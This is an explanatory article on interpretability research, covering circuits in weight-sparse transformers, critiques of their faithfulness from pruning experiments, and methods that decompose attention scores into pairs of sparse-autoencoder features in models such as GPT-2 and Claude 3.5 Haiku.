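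A limit on non-zero weights makes training favour some sets of channels over other, equivalent sets. Suppose two key channels each read from five different entries of the residual stream, which takes 10 weights. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees mixes them, so each new channel reads from all ten entries. The head still computes the same scores, but the two channels now take 20 weights. The same argument applies to the value channels and to the residual stream itself. Sparse training therefore favours channels that each depend on few inputs, and these are more likely to correspond to a single concept.

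### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that performs it. A node is an MLP neuron, a single query, key or value channel, or one entry of the residual stream where a layer reads from it or writes to it. They measure the size of this circuit by the number of non-zero weights between its nodes, which they call edges. Each edge is a single number in a matrix, not a link between two positions in the text.

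Every node has a trainable number, and the node stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The program computes gradients as if this on/off mask were a smooth sigmoid, a method similar to the straight-through estimator. The masks are the same for all prompts and positions. After the search, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

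Gao and colleagues set each node outside the circuit to its average activation over the whole training distribution. This average contains little information about any particular task. Mondorf and colleagues instead averaged over prompts for a single string operation. Edge Pruning swaps activations between paired prompts, but Gao and colleagues decided against this because a swap misses whatever the two prompts have in common. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

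### Closing a string

The simplest of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand lets the model close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The opening token is a bracket followed by the quotation mark.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token embeddings. One is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects that a string starts there. The other is positive on the double mark and negative on the single mark, so it gives the type.
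2. In a head in layer 10, one key channel reads the detector and one value channel reads the type.
3. At the last position, the matching query channel has a constant positive value, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies the type to the last position, where a positive number favours closing with a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 3 and the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other positions. The value is 2 for a double mark, −2 for a single mark and 0 everywhere else. The score at the opening mark is $3 \times 4 / \sqrt{16} = 3$. Its exponential is about 20, and the exponential at each of the other 20 positions is 1, so the opening mark gets half of the attention. The head's output is then about 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single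 mark.

The head uses the key to locate the opening mark and the value to identify its type. The query needs almost no information about the current token. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant on ordinary code, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

Forty-one non-zero weights connect the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model of the same width, a single key channel would have 2,048 incoming weights. Gao and colleagues also looked at what the nodes do on ordinary code. The entry that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, but they chose this example because it is unusually clean. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning everywhere.

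### Counting brackets

Another circuit, which needs two heads, determines whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. A value channel in a layer-2 head responds to opening brackets. The head's queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every position and writes the average of that channel, which estimates the nesting depth.

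A layer-4 head turns this depth estimate into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the estimate as its query and has an attention sink, a learned term in the softmax that lets a head put its attention on nothing. A position that scores 4 below the sink gets under 2% of the attention the two share, and one that scores 4 above gets over 98%. The scores are far below the sink for flat lists, so the head writes almost nothing, and far above it for nested lists, so the head makes the double bracket more likely.

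An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should make predictable mistakes. In this example with invented numbers, the second head switches on at an average of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
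| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it use only one. They call the second mistake context dilution. It occurs in the full, unpruned model, and the errors closely track the residual stream entry that holds the depth estimate.

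The researchers used their account of two heads to predict errors on new inputs, which is better evidence than a small circuit alone. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may average over brackets too, although other mechanisms could also get worse with length.

Gao and colleagues' description is simpler than the model because they removed some parts by hand that seemed redundant, including 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7. They also rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate, and they acknowledge that such rescaling can hide superposition. To check one case, they replaced what layer 3 adds to the depth estimate with a linear function of what layer 2 had written. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed layer 3's contribution, so layer 3 mostly amplifies the earlier signal.

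### Remembering the type of a variable

In the third circuit, the code sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later continue the code with the right operation for that type. A layer-4 head copies the variable's name to the position of the set or string. When the name appears again, a layer-6 head uses it as both query and key, attends to that position and copies the type to the end of the text.

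The mechanism works like a previous-token head followed by an induction head, except that the later head retrieves a variable's type instead of the next word.

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They are confident about the string circuit, reasonably confident about the bracket circuit and less certain about the variable circuit. The number of other connections is a rough guide to how hard it would be to find the circuits without knowing the task in advance.

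| Circuit | Parts in the description | Weights connecting them to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |

### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer weights than the dense model's at any target loss, averaged over the tasks.

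Measuring a circuit's size by its number of weights favours sparse models. If two circuits have the same number of nodes, the one from the dense model will contain far more weights, because almost every possible connection between its nodes is non-zero. The measure is reasonable, since a person reading the circuit has to understand those weights, but a lower count doesn't show that the sparse model needs fewer nodes for a task.

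To test whether each circuit was necessary, the researchers removed only its nodes, and performance on the tasks collapsed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that the results of this test can vary between prompts, using circuits of 20 neurons on 16 short story prompts. Nearly all the circuits reproduced the full model's prediction, and removing a circuit typically cut the probability of the right word to about an eighth of its original value. But for five prompts more than a fifth of the probability remained, and for some of those much of it remained, because other paths supported the same word.

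### Capability, cost and scale

With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, since training can place the same number of connections in more positions. More training data generally improves predictions but makes the circuits larger.

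The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Much of this comes from hardware, because scattered non-zero weights are poorly suited to the GPU units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an H100, those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other units can perform only about 60 trillion. The training method also computes gradients for every zero weight. In a short post on activation, circuit and weight sparsity, Gao calls the compute requirement "terrible" and describes having to train new models as a downside that the team accepts in exchange for very clean circuits.

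Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match dense ones in efficiency, so they don't expect to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to look for mechanisms that also occur in larger dense models.

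### Bridges to a dense model

To connect sparse and dense models, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of maps called a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. One map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other translates them back.

The training also runs hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge at one point and finish in the other, because matching activations alone would not ensure that each model can use the other's activations. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's. With $L$ possible crossing points, there are $2^L$ ways to mix the layers, but the training covers only those with a single switch.

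Researchers can then change a channel in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense one:

$$\Delta h^{\text{dense}} = \gamma \left(a^{\text{other}} - a^{\text{prompt}}\right) g_c.$$

Here $a^{\text{prompt}}$ is channel $c$'s activation on the current prompt, $a^{\text{other}}$ is its activation on a version of the prompt with the opposite answer, $g_c$ is the dense-model direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, and $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength.

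When a string opened with a double quotation mark, changing the channel for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single one. Changing a channel for lines that should end in a colon, such as those beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

The researchers picked these two channels by hand. The results suggest that both models represent the same property, but not that they compute it the same way. A bridge could learn to translate a quotation mark's type even if the dense model used 20 heads to find it. Gao and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

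### A replication that questions the circuits

Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Under that standard, one should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other text, and to swap two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. In early tests, the first condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. For the second, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. This generally worked less well as the weights became sparser, although the circuits got smaller.

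In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were matching a pronoun to a name, a simplified indirect-object task with "him" and "her", and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the first two tasks, the sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's. On the third, this was true of only two of the three sparse models, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly holds without the advantage that counting weights gives sparse models.

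Drori then ran four tests to find out whether the circuits describe what the full model does.

The first used a nonsensical task in which the correct next word after a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a typical probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Nothing would lead the full model to give these answers, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove. This is less surprising given that a model with 10,000 nodes has about $4 \times 10^{87}$ subsets of 30 nodes. Presumably the circuit still uses the model's real information about gender, and the search created only the link from gender to the two odd words.

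The second test concerned an attention head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pronoun circuit contains this head's value channels but none of its query or key channels, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every position. The circuit still gives the right answer because the remaining value channels respond strongly only to names.

The string example shows why this can work. If the head attended equally to all 21 positions, its output would be about 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 1 or −1, but the sign would still be correct. A reader of the pronoun circuit would conclude that the head takes an average, when in the full model it looks up a name. Mean ablation does not prevent this mistake, because constant queries and keys also produce equal scores. The bracket circuit also contains a head described as averaging, but in that case the unpruned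 model's failures support the description.

In the third test, Drori compared individual nodes before and after pruning and found three that had changed:

- One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.
- Another gave the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence in the circuit, but did not depend on that name in the full model.
- A third distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

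The first change may be fairly harmless because the node still separates male names from female names, with a higher value for male names in both cases. The other two are more serious because the nodes carry information in the circuit that they don't carry in the full model. A test of necessity may not detect this, since removing a node can damage the full model whatever the node does there.

The last test used new prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the answer is "him". A model can get this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work if the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the prompts used for pruning. The full model was 89% accurate when the names differed in gender and 81% accurate when they had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times,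 and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they evidently used the second rule, unlike the full model.

Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would fix this case, but for a more complicated task, researchers may not know which alternative rules their prompts don't exclude.

### Normalisation, and what the critique covers

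Drori suspected that normalisation helps pruned circuits succeed. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and before the final prediction, so removing nodes increases the effect of those that remain. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the whole vector has length 50. After rescaling to length 1, the part that favours the answer is 0.1. A circuit with only 5 of these nodes adds 0.5, but if the vector has shrunk to length 2, rescaling turns this into 0.25, so the circuit favours the answer more strongly than the full model does.

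When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the change improved the circuits from a larger model but worsened those from a smaller one, so normalisation is only part of the problem.

Drori emphasises that the critique applies to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training. It also doesn't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked their three explanations with patching experiments, which Drori did not run on the automatically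 extracted circuits. But the factor of 16 comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison over many tasks, which used circuits that nobody had interpreted by hand.

Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method and explained that a search can find removals whose effects cancel out. Their remedy was to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove.

### Explaining one weight at a time

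All these circuits depend on the choice of task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead ask when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that might describe those positions.

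To test a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then do the opposite. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the increase from removing the weight entirely, and $\text{CE}_f$ and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ are the losses in the two tests, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}.$$

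A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the loss rises by 0.00004 when the weight is active only where $f$ is true, the recovery is 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept a description if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and $f$ is true at no more than half of positions. One weight in a model by Gao and colleagues matters only at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

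The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with an acceptable description. For the strictest measure, the average score over ten new pieces of text had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
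| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new text. The stricter measure lowers all the figures but increases the ratio of sparse to dense. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

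These results avoid Drori's main objection, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact. But most non-zero weights still have no reliable description, and the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. The functions use only a few neighbouring tokens. The sampled weights also come from the MLP layers, so the percentages don't apply to attention heads, whose weights often depend on words much further away.

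One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights divide this role more finely. They have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Making an existing model sparse

Making an existing model's weights sparse would remove the need to train from scratch. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each dimension between $A$ and $B$ is a new unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. The fit minimises the error on activations that occur in the model, so it doesn't waste weights on directions the model rarely uses.

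They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which raised the loss to 3.90, then lowered it to 3.44 by adjusting the non-zero values. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45, using about 140 times as many tokens. Circuits from the two models were similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, including the indirect-object task, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary.

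However, this is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' method, because about 32% of the weights in both models were non-zero, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The model trained from scratch also had no limit on its activations. In Yan and colleagues' one example from an attention head, removing a single query unit in layer 9 moved the head's attention sharply towards the first token.

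Deleting small or unimportant weights from a trained model seems to work less well. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer that classifies images and compared circuits for 100 classes. The method addresses two of Drori's objections. It searches for circuits that reproduce the model's own decisions rather than the correct labels, and it prevents normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes when others are removed. Zhang compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

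| | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit's share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights overall. At 70% sparsity, for example, a circuit has 24.2% of the remaining 30% of weights, or 7.3% of the original number, which is about a third of the dense model's 22.8%. The number of nodes went up slightly. Without the correction for normalisation, the pruned models' circuits looked smaller than the dense model's, so the same correction might also change the comparison between sparse and dense language models.

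The circuits contain weights that matter for their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights in a class's circuit, which undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation the model has already learned. The vision experiments can't show whether individual heads became simpler internally, because Zhang treats all of a head's query channels as one node, and does the same for its keys and values. The analysis therefore can't distinguish a head that reads one feature from a head that mixes many.

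## Splitting an attention score into pairs of learned features

An attention score is a sum over pairs of features, so researchers who have a list of features can calculate how much each pair contributes. They can do this even in an ordinary dense model, without changing its weights. They usually get the list by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

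### What the features explain and what they miss

An SAE has an encoder, which sets the strength of each feature, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the active ones. Training minimises the squared error of the result plus a penalty on the strengths. Some error always remains, so the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i = \sum_a \alpha_a f_a + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the reconstruction error. The vector at the key position has the same three parts, and the QK circuit combines each part on one side with each part on the other. With 50 active features on each side, this adds 204 terms to the 2,500 pairs of features, and 103 of the added terms involve an error vector.

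*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) includes the error terms, so the terms add up to exactly the score. But an error vector has no description, so any part of the score that depends on it remains unexplained. The fractions captured at the query and the key also multiply, so if the features capture 90% of what a head reads at each, the feature pairs account for only 81% of the score. SAE training makes the error vector short, but a short vector can still have a large effect if it lies in a direction to which the QK circuit is sensitive.

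Normalisation of the residual stream and rotary position embeddings both complicate the calculation. Kamath and colleagues treat normalisation as a linear step for a given prompt. Rotary embeddings, which many models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so part of the score comes from position rather than from the residual stream.

The idea is slightly older than this work. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used SAE features to explain attention inside a circuit. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns the feature pairs into rules such as "if $a$ came earlier and the current token is $b$, make this output feature more likely".

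### Names and positions in a name mover

In the indirect-object task, researchers already know which properties of a prompt matter, so they can build a dictionary from labels instead of training an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by the indirect object (Alice), the subject (John) and the order of the two names. Their query feature for "the indirect object is Alice" is the head's average query over prompts where this is true, minus its average query over all prompts. They computed key features the same way, so each query or key is approximately an average plus three features. To check the dictionary, they swapped one feature for another and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after a real swap of activations. The answers matched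 more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit they tested.

They then split the scores of head 0 in layer 10 (L10 H0, counting from zero), one of the name movers. Three query features and three key features make nine pairs. When the head attends from the final "to", only two of the nine pairs contribute scores far from zero at each name.

| Query feature | Key feature | Where the pair matters | Effect |
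| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subject | subject | first "John" | lowers the score |
| order of names | order of names | both names | separates the two names |
| indirect object | indirect object | "Alice" | lowers the score |

The first two rows fit Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to John. The third row was unexpected. L10 H0 lowers the scores of both names and favours Alice only because it lowers hers less. The information about Alice in its query comes from two name movers in layer 9, which have already copied her name to the final position. Those two heads don't lower Alice's score themselves, but if the information they supply makes L10 H0 do so, ablating them should make L10 H0 attend to Alice more strongly.

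The result depends on how one builds the dictionary, since Makelov and colleagues got less sparse patterns with other methods. The averages also include whatever all the prompts have in common. Every prompt has names at these two positions, so the nine pairs can't show why the head attends to names rather than to other words.

### A sparse mask over feature pairs

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), a project in Lee Sharkey's stream of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, describes a search for feature pairs without choosing a task in advance. The researchers trained two dictionaries for a layer of GPT-2 small, one for queries and one for keys. Each dictionary takes the residual stream as input and has 2,400 features, which are shared by all 12 heads in the layer.

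The dictionaries were trained mainly to reproduce the attention weights rather than the queries and keys, because much of the variation in these vectors has no effect on attention. If one position has a score of 5 and another −5, lowering the second to −8 makes no practical difference. The main loss is the KL divergence between the true attention weights and those computed from the rebuilt queries and keys, plus a penalty on active features. Two further terms combine rebuilt queries with true keys, and true queries with rebuilt keys. Without these, the dictionaries could rotate all queries and keys together and still get the same scores. An early attempt to reproduce the vectors directly needed about 16,000 features to get attention weights of similar accuracy.

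The second stage finds out which pairs matter. For each head $h$, a matrix $M_h$ holds the score that each query feature and key feature produce together at unit strength. Its largest entries are a poor guide, because two features with a large entry may never occur in the same text or may only ever be weakly active. The researchers therefore gave each entry a trainable mask value, starting at 1, and computed the score as

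$$\hat{s}_{ij} = a_i^\top (M_h \odot m_h)\, b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ list the strengths of the query and key features, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With the dictionaries already trained, the mask minimises

$$\text{KL}(A, \hat{A}) + \lambda \sum |m|^{1/2},$$

where $A$ is the true attention pattern and $\hat{A}$ is the one from the masked scores. The second term is an L0.5 penalty, a compromise between L0 and L1. A mask value of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the penalty, ten times as much as under L1, so small values come under strong pressure to reach zero.

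For layers 2, 6 and 10, the masks kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million entries (less than 0.1%). This reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the features had died in training, meaning they were never active.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible entries for 12 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 |
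| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 |

The researchers estimate that the masks removed 80–90% of the entries between live features, though their counts imply at least 89%. The reduction is substantial, but 25,000 entries are still far too many to read. A single attention edge has at most about 400 pairs even before masking, because only 14 to 20 features are active at once in each dictionary.

When GPT-2 ran with the rebuilt attention patterns, it recovered almost all the performance it loses when a layer's patterns are set to zero. The researchers point out that this is an easy test to pass, because zeroing the patterns does relatively little damage. The individual patterns they plotted also looked accurate, with minor discrepancies where attention was more spread out.

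In L10 H0, the most active pair on indirect-object prompts matched a key feature for names with a query feature that apparently responds to prepositions and conjunctions. This pair shows why the head attends to names, which the labelled dictionary could not show. Another query feature, active on titles such as "Mr", also matched the key feature for names. The researchers suggest that the model may have several name movers because there are several reasons to look for a name, with different heads handling different reasons.

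The same top pair appeared in L10 H7, a negative name mover, so a head that promotes names and one that suppresses them can compute where to attend in much the same way. The difference must lie in the OV circuit, which this method leaves out. Other pairs linked months to numbers that might be dates. Others linked a query feature that is active on much of the text to the first token, where many heads attend by default. Many pairs had no clear interpretation.

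### One partner for each feature

The mask allows any query feature to pair with any number of key features. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter version called QK diagonalisation, in which the first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. A head's score could then be described by a list of feature pairs instead of a large table.

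In these preliminary experiments at Anthropic, the simplest version, which gave each feature a single number at each position, did not work well. The team struggled to get the normalised error in the attention patterns down to about 0.25 while using far fewer features than the head has dimensions. Nearly all of the contribution came from roughly 1,000 induction features, however many others the team added. These features often did something more specific than copy a repeated token. One handled repeated surnames, and another words for spatial directions.

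Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single-number features can't describe attention faithfully, although they don't rule out a training problem. Strict pairing is awkward for the name movers, for example, because the key feature for names has at least two partners, and a one-to-one dictionary would need a separate copy of it for each. The team therefore moved on to features with several dimensions on each side.

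### From the score to what the head writes

Knowing why a head attends to "Sally" is of limited use without knowing what it copies from there. Kamath and colleagues connect the two through an attribution graph like those for the sparse GPT-2. For every link that crosses positions, they calculate each head's share, which they call its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = \alpha_s \alpha_t \left( f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s \right) A^h_{ts}.$$

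The source feature $f_s$ has strength $\alpha_s$ at the position the head reads from, and the target feature $f_t$ has strength $\alpha_t$ at the position the head writes to. $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight between these two positions. The part in brackets measures how well the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, the two strengths are 2 and 1.5, and the bracketed term is 0.5 for each of two heads. If the first head's attention weight is 0.8 and the second's is 0.05, their loadings are 1.2 and 0.075. The first head accounts for nearly all of the link, so its query-key pairs are the ones to examine.

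This calculation only works if information passes through one attention layer at a time. In earlier attribution graphs, two features could be many layers apart, with chains of heads between them. Across ten layers of GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of 12 heads or bypass them at each layer, which gives about 138 billion routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and linking only neighbouring layers. However, they have to approximate the MLPs' effects with gradients, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt they analysed.

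### Examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads that copied the name matched general name features and features for names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads had moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", much as previous-token heads do.

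To test the explanation, the team suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the important heads read it as a key. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. The team had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads for this. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number of heads needed by more than half, probably because later heads otherwise compensated.

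A test with a longer name showed that one head can use two separate matches. After "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "the token after Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairing a query feature from one match with a key feature from the other contributed little to the attention score. No single pair of directions could produce this pattern, which is further evidence for multidimensional features.

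For the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the model answers "grand". Query features for opposites and key features for adjectives contributed to the attention score at "petit". Suppressing the features for opposites made the model predict French synonyms of "small" instead. Draye and colleagues' account of the sparse GPT-2 is similar, but they did not test it by intervening on features.

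In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, a "correct answer" feature on the tokens for 1945 attracted attention from the final position. Part of this attention came from the query's constant bias, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature for answering multiple-choice questions strengthened the effect. The team then weakened the "correct answer" feature at the right option and strengthened it at a wrong one. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation. They could not find out how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the relevant inputs.

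Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance" heads, which attend when two properties fit, and "discordance" heads, which attend when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while the pair of "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so the operation is not specific to colours.

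### From one prompt to a general description

A pair that explains one prompt may cover only a small part of what a head does, so Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on that prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used the same attributions to study heads on a broad range of text, with a dictionary of 10 million features. A full mask over pairs from such a dictionary would have $10^{14}$ entries per head, whereas attributions require only the features active on the text being studied.

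One head in Haiku connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, which is tokenized as "1" and "776". The attributions paired the matching tokens, as expected. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs had given no sign of this limit. The head also had two unrelated functions, involving newlines and long words.

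The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a role in other texts, where it uses different features but the pairs follow the same pattern. The key feature represents content that the model has marked as relevant, and the query feature represents an expectation of that content. Although these pairs would appear as separate entries in a list, Luger and colleagues tentatively regard them as one operation.

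In another case, a pair of features led to a successful prediction. A head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which seemed meaningless until the attributions showed a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had put that feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian organisation. Luger and colleagues suspected that the later head links mismatched places. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

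### Dependence on the dictionary

The model determines the total score, but how that score divides into pairs depends on the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues found almost the same reconstructions with a second set of labels, which combined each name with the order of the names. With those labels, the same score would split into different pairs. Choosing between the two sets is fairly easy here because the combined features were close to sums of the separate ones, but for most text nobody has labels to compare against.

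SAEs also missed information that the labels captured. In the queries of L10 H0, SAEs trained on the task found features for many indirect objects but few for subjects, although removing either kind of information changed the logit difference by about 0.5. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the indirect-object features in the activations, the SAEs found more of the subjects. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that matters because another is slightly stronger, which could leave the subject–subject pair in L10 H0 off the list.

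The order of the names had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features with no clear meaning. If the key features split in the same way, one pair would become at least 100.

Defenders of the method can reply that an intervention tests a pair of features however the pair was found. If suppressing the feature for names of aunts and uncles in a few heads' keys stops the model from repeating "Sally", those heads use the information, even if another dictionary would divide it differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides broader evidence from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which SAE features would strongly affect attention in the next layer. Removing a feature with a predicted role in queries typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison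 feature, depending on the model and layer. For keys, the factor was 9 to 37.

These tests show that features in the dictionary matter, but they can't reveal features that the dictionary lacks. Training the dictionary on attention patterns, as the mask project did, reduces the risk of missing a relevant feature. One could also avoid a trained dictionary, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, or repeat the name-mover analysis with several SAEs and check whether they predict the same intervention effects.

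### Competition between positions

The other objection is that a high score does not by itself explain attention, because any part of the score that is equal at every position cancels in the softmax. Liu and Deng found that the scores between features in Llama 3.1 were almost all negative on average, but this does not show how strongly the model's heads attend.

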